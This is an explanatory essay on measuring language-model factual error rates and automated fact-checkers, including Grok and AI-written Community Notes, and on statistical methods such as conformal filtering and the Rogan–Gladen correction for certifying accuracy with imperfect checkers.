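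OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) compares models on three sets of difficult prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer on medical, legal and financial prompts and about 30% fewer on the others. Such comparisons also depend on the grader. In the third row of the table above, gpt-5-thinking's true error rate is 77% lower than GPT-4o's, but its published rate is 65% lower.

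For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a measure of whether the model repeats the specific error that a user flagged. This is closer to a test with known answers because the grader only has to look for one statement, but it still depends on whether the user was right.

The published rates for Astra were unstable. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch announcement:

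| Version | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| After republication | 2.0% | 9.4% |
| A day later | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, the software around it and the particular run. Variation of that size could bring a 4.2% error rate close to zero or double it. Astra beat Sol in every version, but it would have passed a 3% limit only on the afternoon of the launch. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that the system card did not give the number of test items.

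The factual-error sections of the cards for GPT-5.2, the August version of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no new comparison with human judgments. The 75% agreement from August 2025 therefore appears to be the latest published validation, although the models and their error rates have changed since.

OpenAI appears to be the only large developer that has published an error rate for ordinary conversations. According to hugobowne in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports tests for two kinds of hallucination and for resistance to false premises. The main result is a ranking, in which the model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty.

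### AI-written Community Notes

Users of the social media platform X can propose Community Notes, which are short, sourced corrections to posts. X displays a note only if raters who have often disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. X also lets AI systems write notes on posts that users have flagged as potentially misleading.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran such a system for three months from November 2025. Grok, X's AI model, gathered evidence from the web and from X. GPT-5-mini then decided whether each post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 notes people had written on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

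Raters preferred the AI notes to human notes. On a scale from 0 to 100, politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher, and the gap was smaller among raters with stronger political leanings, especially on the right. The preference was weaker when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. Of these comparisons, 71% were ties, and the AI note scored higher in 54% of the rest.

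Higher helpfulness ratings don't show that the AI notes were more accurate. The AI notes were rated more helpful because raters thought they had better sources and less biased language. On posts with both kinds of notes, raters gave "incorrect" as a reason about equally often, in 24.0% of critical ratings for AI notes and 22.6% for human ones. These percentages are not error rates, since they cover only critical ratings and a rater can be wrong about what is incorrect.

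Raters were also more likely to call AI notes unnecessary (36.6% of critical ratings, compared with 25.7%). This often happened when the system took a joke, satire or an opinion literally. A checker for chatbot answers could likewise reject a joke or a line of fiction as a false claim.

The study provides even less information about missed falsehoods. The system declined to write a note on about 36% of the flagged posts it retrieved, usually because it judged that readers were unlikely to find them misleading. The ratings cover only the notes it wrote, so they don't show how many of the other posts were false.

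X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. AI systems get access to a post only after enough users have flagged it, so their notes tend to appear later and collect fewer ratings, which lowers their scores. Under the display rule, people vet the notes before most users see them. *Columbia Journalism Review* found that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day, while a May 2026 article that Li and Bakker cite attributes half of all notes to eight bots. Raters have more work as the share of AI notes grows.

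### Grok as a fact-checker

X users can also tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true. Nobody vets these answers before they appear. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, a rival chatbot, between February and September 2025. They had professional fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts.

| Whose ratings | Agreement |
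|---|---|
| Grok and fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |
| Grok and Perplexity, on all posts that both rated | 52.6% |

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a later version with 188 posts, in which Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. These similar rates do not show that Grok is as accurate as the fact-checkers, and with reference labels this uncertain, the comparison cannot be used to calculate a false accept rate. Many of the disagreements were also mild. Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts, one true and one false, on only 13.6% of posts.

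Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which people asked Grok to check something. Of the 19,042 posts in their final sample that Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4% true. By comparison, PolitiFact rated only about a quarter of the claims used by DeVerna and colleagues "true" or "mostly true". Tests built from fact-checkers' archives therefore contain too few true claims to represent even the posts that people doubt.

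The 51.4% is Grok's own count, so Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge a sample of 600 requests. Where Perplexity could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. If Perplexity was always right and the sample was typical, Grok's false accept rate was about 15% and its false reject rate about 21%, not counting posts that Grok called mixed. These estimates would be too high if only Perplexity was wrong in some cases, and too low if both systems made the same mistakes, perhaps because they found the same web pages.

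At these error rates, about a fifth of Grok's "false" verdicts are wrong. If Grok checked a chatbot's claims and 5% of those claims were false, about 83% of its "false" verdicts would be wrong.

Grok also gives little evidence for its verdicts, so an enforcer could not defend a rejection based on them. Of its answers, 30.4% named a source or included a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

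Breaking news is especially difficult because reliable sources may not exist yet. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory verdicts. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that during another conflict in the Middle East, Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated material but at other times answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers. ASL19 analysed replies that mentioned the fact-checking organisation Factnameh, so its sample favours cases in which Grok had found professional work to rely on.

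### What a wrong verdict does to readers

A checker's mistakes matter more if people believe them. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested whether people do in two experiments with 705 adults in the United States. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each headline, and rated it again. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.1 with web search and had either left-leaning or right-leaning sources and instructions. They labelled 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the experiment, the chatbot's leaning and whether the headline was true. The table shows the average change in trust.

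| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Calling a true headline false reduced trust by about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. This effect was two to four times as large as that of calling a false headline true. Whether the chatbot's politics matched the participant's made little difference. But the researchers did not assign the wrong verdicts at random. The chatbots probably erred on less clear-cut headlines, where people may respond differently to any verdict.

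In the first experiment, a verdict of "unverifiable" reduced trust in true headlines by almost two-thirds of a point. An enforcer that attached a warning to every undecided claim, instead of blocking it, could therefore make users doubt many true claims.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), an older experiment, shows that a checker that is good at spotting falsehoods can still do harm. ChatGPT 3.5 identified false headlines accurately, but its verdicts did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. According to He and colleagues, it labelled only 15% of true headlines as true. People believed true headlines less when it labelled them false, and believed dubious headlines more when its verdict was unsure. He and colleagues found the opposite effect of unsure verdicts on false headlines, so readers' reactions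 to an undecided verdict may depend on its wording.

These experiments tested labels, but a truthfulness rule might remove rejected claims without telling the user. Users would then miss some true claims but would not come to distrust them. Claims that the checker wrongly accepted could do more damage under such a rule. He and colleagues cite research showing that when some false headlines carry warnings, people find the unlabelled false ones more believable. Users who know that a checker has approved everything a chatbot tells them may likewise put more trust in the falsehoods it missed.

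## Statistical guarantees built on an imperfect checker

An enforcer can make a statistical guarantee without a near-perfect checker. People can label a sample of the model's answers, and the enforcer can measure the checker against those labels. One method uses the labels to decide which claims to delete from new answers. Another uses them to correct the checker's estimate of how often the model is wrong.

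### Deleting claims below a calibrated threshold

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to turn almost any score into a decision rule with a known error rate. The adapted method guarantees that a chosen share of answers, such as 90%, will contain no false claim after filtering.

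The method first scores each claim, with higher scores for claims more likely to be true. The paper's most successful scoring method had GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and counted how many of those answers supported the claim.

People then label every claim in a set of calibration answers. For each answer, the method finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. Suppose the claims about the lighthouse received these scores:

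| Claim | Score | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse opened in 1874 | 0.95 | True |
| Ann Reed designed the lighthouse | 0.90 | True |
| The lighthouse got an electric lamp in 1931 | 0.70 | False |
| Ann Reed built the harbour wall | 0.40 | True |

The threshold for this answer is just above 0.70. It removes the wrong date, but also the true claim about the harbour wall. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible threshold because no claims need to be removed.

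With 99 calibration answers and a 10% error target, the method picks the 90th smallest of these 99 thresholds. The system then deletes every claim in a new answer that scores below that threshold. In general, with n calibration answers and an error target α, the method picks the kth smallest threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

The guarantee depends on a new answer's lowest safe threshold, which is unknown. If the answer comes from the same source as the other 99, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90, in which case the chosen threshold is high enough to remove all the answer's false claims.

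The guarantee doesn't depend on how accurate the scores are. Even random scores would give the same guarantee, but many false claims would then score highly, so the threshold would be high and little text would survive. A better checker lets users keep more of each answer under the same guarantee.

### How much text survived

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowdworkers' labels. They then split each dataset in half 1,000 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. On average, the share of answers without a false claim closely matched the target. The table gives approximate results for one setting on each dataset.

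| Material | Answers with no false claim, before | After | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% | 80% | half |
| Questions typed into Google | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
| Competition mathematics | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

The filter often removed the most specific details. In a biography of the Japanese voice actor Katsunosuke Hori, it kept his profession and the fact that he worked in anime and video games, but deleted his date of birth and every role. It deleted everything about the high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera, and the system replied that it was uncertain.

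An empty answer counts as free of error, so a filter can meet any target by deleting every claim. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measured how many answers kept at least one claim, and whether what remained was enough to answer the question. Even when the models were given a relevant reference text with each question, strict targets left many answers empty or uninformative. Using a larger language model to score the claims did not reliably help. A model with 184 million parameters, which compared each claim with the reference text, did about as well as much larger ones with less than a hundredth of the computation.

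After filtering, a language model usually joins the remaining claims into readable prose. The guarantee covers the final text only if this step adds no claims. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that this rewriting can introduce falsehoods, and proposes calibrating how the model generates answers instead of filtering them afterwards.

These results are for error rates well above the earlier strict target of 1% of answers. With 50 calibration answers, the lowest error rate the method can guarantee is about 2%. With 99 it can guarantee 1%, but the threshold is then the highest of the 99 scores, so a single falsehood with a very high score would determine how much text every user loses.

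Some variants give a weaker guarantee. *IntroConformal* (2026), a method for models that describe images, limits the expected share of false claims among those it keeps. A 5% limit would permit one false claim in every 20-claim answer, which a strict rule would not allow.

### Chains of reasoning

Deleting claims one by one can break an argument. In an example from *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025), a model working on a problem about points on a straight line wrote two expressions for the slope and then set them equal. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter deleted the second expression but kept the step that used it.

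Rubin-Toles and colleagues propose a stricter standard, "coherent factuality", under which each step must follow from the earlier steps, the question and accepted background knowledge. GPT-4o first maps which steps depend on which. The filter then keeps a step only if it also keeps everything that step depends on. The researchers calibrate the threshold as before, but an answer's lowest safe threshold must now leave a coherent argument.

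On competition mathematics problems, the method kept about 80% of the steps when about 90% of the filtered answers met the stricter standard, and nearly 90% of the steps when 85% of the answers met it. The older filter missed its targets by this standard. With a 10% error target, 64% of the error-free outputs from either method still contained the correct final answer, so users would often receive a correct but unfinished solution.

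The filtered text was also a useful starting point. GPT made errors on 28% of the problems when it answered them from scratch. The error rate fell to about 11% when it filled in the gaps in its own filtered answer, and to 17% when it started from the older filter's output.

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that an accurate map of the dependencies may not be available in practice. Rubin-Toles and colleagues found that GPT-4o had trouble mapping long answers. The guarantee still holds with a poor map if people judge the filtered arguments directly, but the filter may remove more text. The researchers also tried labels that take less work to produce because they assume the map is right. With these labels, results on a second set of reasoning problems deviated from the target, possibly because of errors in the maps.

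The method suits proofs and calculations better than ordinary factual answers. When the researchers tried to map how the claims in biographies depend on each other, the results were nonsensical, because a person's date of birth, for example, does not depend on their profession.

### What the labels and the sample can promise

The filter can only remove falsehoods that are labelled as such. Mohri and Hashimoto note that the guarantee holds for any definition of a correct claim, including the verdict of an automated fact-checker. Chen and colleagues used gpt-5-nano to label the claims, after comparing its labels with human ones. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) also allows a model to decide whether the reference answer supports a claim. When a model does the labelling, the guarantee is that 90% of filtered answers contain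 nothing that model would reject, but those answers may still contain false claims.

Errors in the human labels also weaken the guarantee. Suppose ten claims survive in each answer and 1% of the surviving claims are falsehoods the labellers missed. If the mistakes are independent, about 10% of the answers labelled error-free contain at least one. A nominal 90% guarantee would then leave only about 81% of answers free of error. A 1% miss rate is not especially pessimistic, given that specialists checking research reports overlooked more than a quarter of the planted errors.

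The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the enforcer might have drawn. An enforcer who draws one set and keeps using its threshold may end up above or below the target. With 99 calibration answers and a 90% target, the true share of clean answers will be below 90% nearly half the time, and below 85% about 6% of the time.

A certificate would normally need a guarantee about the specific threshold in use. To be 95% confident that at least 99% of filtered answers are clean, an enforcer would need 299 calibration answers and would have to use the highest of their thresholds. At 20 claims per answer, the enforcer would have to label about 6,000 claims, not much less than the 7,000 needed to prove that a checker meets the strict limit. Conformal filtering therefore doesn't require an excellent checker, but it still requires thousands of accurate labels.

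### An average can hide a bad subject

Suppose one question in ten is about medicines. If 95% of the filtered answers on other subjects are free of errors but only 45% of those about medicines are, the overall figure is still 90% (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45%). The filter would meet its target even though most answers about medicines contained an error.

This happens because the same threshold applies to every subject. It may be higher than necessary on easy questions, where false claims tend to get low scores, and so remove true claims. It may be too low to remove false claims on hard questions, where the model confidently repeats the same falsehood.

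*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) measures how large the gap can be. The system generates several answers to a question, scores them and returns those that pass a threshold. The paper's method adjusts this threshold to features of the question, such as the scoring model's estimate of its difficulty. The table shows how often the returned set contained at least one correct answer, both with a single threshold and with a version of the method that includes a safety margin.

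| Test | Target | Single threshold, average | Single threshold, worst group | Adjusted threshold, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated questions | 90% | 90.2% | 57.4% | 89.1% |
| School mathematics | 95% | 95.1% | 79.9% | 88.8% |
| General knowledge | 75% | 74.9% | 56.7% | 74.6% |

On average, a single threshold met or nearly met the target in all three tests, but it missed by 15 to 33 points in the worst group. Adjusting the threshold removed most of the gap, though the hardest school mathematics problems still fell 6 points short.

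The guarantee in these tests is much weaker than a truthfulness rule, because a set of answers can contain one correct answer and several wrong ones. On the school mathematics problems, the adjusted version returned an average of 4.6 of the five candidate answers, so users would still have had to work out which were right.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) comes closer to what an enforcer needs. Its method filters false claims and gives a separate guarantee for each group of questions. The groups have to be defined in advance, and each needs its own calibration answers. If there were 50 subjects, each with 99 answers containing 20 claims apiece, people would have to label 99,000 claims. Even then, the guarantee for medicine would be an average over questions about common painkillers and questions about rare drug interactions. As Ye and colleagues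 note, no method can give an exact guarantee for every individual question without further assumptions.

Another solution, proposed in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024), is to weaken the guarantee on hard questions, where a strict one would delete too much of the answer. An enforcer with a fixed tolerance for error could not accept this, but a rule against negligent falsehoods might allow it if the system told users how reliable each answer was.

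### Correcting a measured error rate

An enforcer may want to certify a model's average error rate without filtering its answers. The share of claims that a checker rejects is a biased estimate of that rate. If the enforcer knows the checker's two error rates, it can remove the bias with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening.

With prevalence p, false accept rate a and false reject rate r, the checker rejects a share f of all claims, where

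f = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)r.

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction,

p = (f − r) / (1 − a − r).

The checker in the earlier example accepts 20% of false claims and rejects 10% of true ones. If it rejects 13.5% of a model's claims, the corrected estimate of the share that are false is (0.135 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 5%, so the raw rejection rate is almost three times the corrected estimate.

The correction works well if a and r are known exactly, but in practice the enforcer has to estimate them from labelled claims. The next table shows the effect of a small error in the estimate of r when everything else is exact.

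| Estimated false reject rate | Corrected prevalence when the truth is 5% | When the truth is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 7.6% | 51.4% |
| 10% (correct) | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| 12% | 2.2% | 48.5% |
| 14% | below zero | 47.0% |

An error of two percentage points in r hardly matters when half the claims are false, but when only 5% are false, it can raise the estimate by half or cut it by more than half. Most of the rejected claims are then true, so the formula subtracts one number from another that is only slightly larger. Estimating r to within two points with 95% confidence takes about 860 labelled true claims. An error in the false accept rate, a, changes the estimate much less. If a were 20% but the enforcer believed it was 30%, the estimate would rise only from 5% to 5.8%.

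### Intervals and the cost of labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. They add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the checker's error rates and the rejection rate. When they simulated a judge that accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones, intervals based on the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while their 95% intervals did about 95% of the time.

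These intervals can be wide. Lee and colleagues tested them on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models' replies is better. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the intervals for six models' win rates were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Such intervals may be enough to separate a strong model from a weak one, but they are too wide to certify an error rate of a few percent.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to build an interval by simulation. GPT-5.4 sorted 65,704 pairs from reviews of scientific papers into similar and not similar. People had labelled 164 pairs, and GPT-5.4 was right on 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 others. The researchers redrew the sample of papers and GPT-5.4's two error rates 10,000 times, applied the correction each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They redrew whole papers because results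 from one paper may be related. An enforcer should likewise redraw whole answers rather than single claims.

This judge is fairly accurate, but its three mistakes on 94 dissimilar pairs are consistent with an error rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. If only a few percent of all pairs were similar, that uncertainty could be larger than the proportion being estimated.

Once people are labelling claims anyway, the enforcer could skip the checker and count the false ones. Lee and colleagues found that, if the checker's verdicts are free and unlimited, the corrected estimate needs fewer labels than this direct count only when the checker is accurate enough for how common false claims are. Their formula implies that both of the checker's error rates would have to be below about 4% for a model with 5% false claims, and below about 1% for a model with 1% false claims. None of the seven judges they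 tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

Another approach, prediction-powered inference, uses the checker to supplement a random sample of labelled claims from the model being tested. It adjusts the checker's estimate for all the claims by the average difference between the labels and the checker's verdicts in the sample. A refined version, PPI++, gives the checker less weight when it is less informative. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

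The table applies the published formulas to the example checker. It gives the number of randomly chosen claims that people would have to label to estimate a 5% error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence and unlimited checker verdicts.

| Method | Claims to label |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 7,300 |
| Prediction-powered inference, basic version | 3,800 |
| Human labels alone | 1,800 |
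| PPI++ | 1,500 |

The checker saves about a fifth of the human work at best, and using it with the wrong method increases that work several times over. A more accurate checker would save more. If the checker's error rates stay the same, the savings shrink as models make fewer errors.

### When the outputs change

Both the filter and the corrected estimates depend on the labelled answers resembling the answers the enforcer wants to certify. That resemblance can weaken as developers replace their models and users ask about new subjects.

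Chen and colleagues tested how changing the model affects the conformal filter. They set the threshold using claims from GPT-4 and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of clean answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict, and the drop was largest in mathematics. Some scoring methods still met the target but deleted many more true claims, and they did not work equally well with other models.

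In another test, the researchers replaced some true claims in biographies with plausible false ones, and the share of clean answers fell sharply. Adding enough false claims of the same kind to the calibration answers brought the filter back to its target but left many more answers empty. An enforcer would also have to know in advance roughly how common the new errors would be.

The Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid if the model starts to make more or fewer errors, provided that the checker's false accept and false reject rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, needs fresh labels from each model. With Rogan–Gladen, an enforcer might therefore be tempted to measure a checker's error rates once and reuse them for every model.

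Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can fail. Fiedler had two language models judge the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to multiple-choice questions. Gemma's true lead in accuracy on the biology questions was 4.8 points. The table gives the estimates of that lead with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
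|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates shared between models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse and put the wrong model ahead with apparent confidence. The judge was much better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma's, so no single pair of error rates fitted both. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead. Fiedler recommends checking the judge's error rates on every model first, which takes much of the labour that sharing them was meant to save. Godbole and Jia had similar problems when they reused one model's labels for others.

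Training a model on the checker's verdicts can also invalidate the calibration, because the model's remaining errors may no longer resemble the ones people labelled.

An enforcer could look for such changes by regularly labelling a fresh sample of filtered answers. Suppose the target is for 90% of answers to contain no falsehood, and the enforcer checks 100 answers a month and recalibrates if 16 or more contain one. It would raise a false alarm in about 4% of months. If the true share of answers without a falsehood fell to 80%, each monthly check would have an 87% chance of detecting the change. If the share fell only to 87%, the check would miss the change more than three-quarters of the time.
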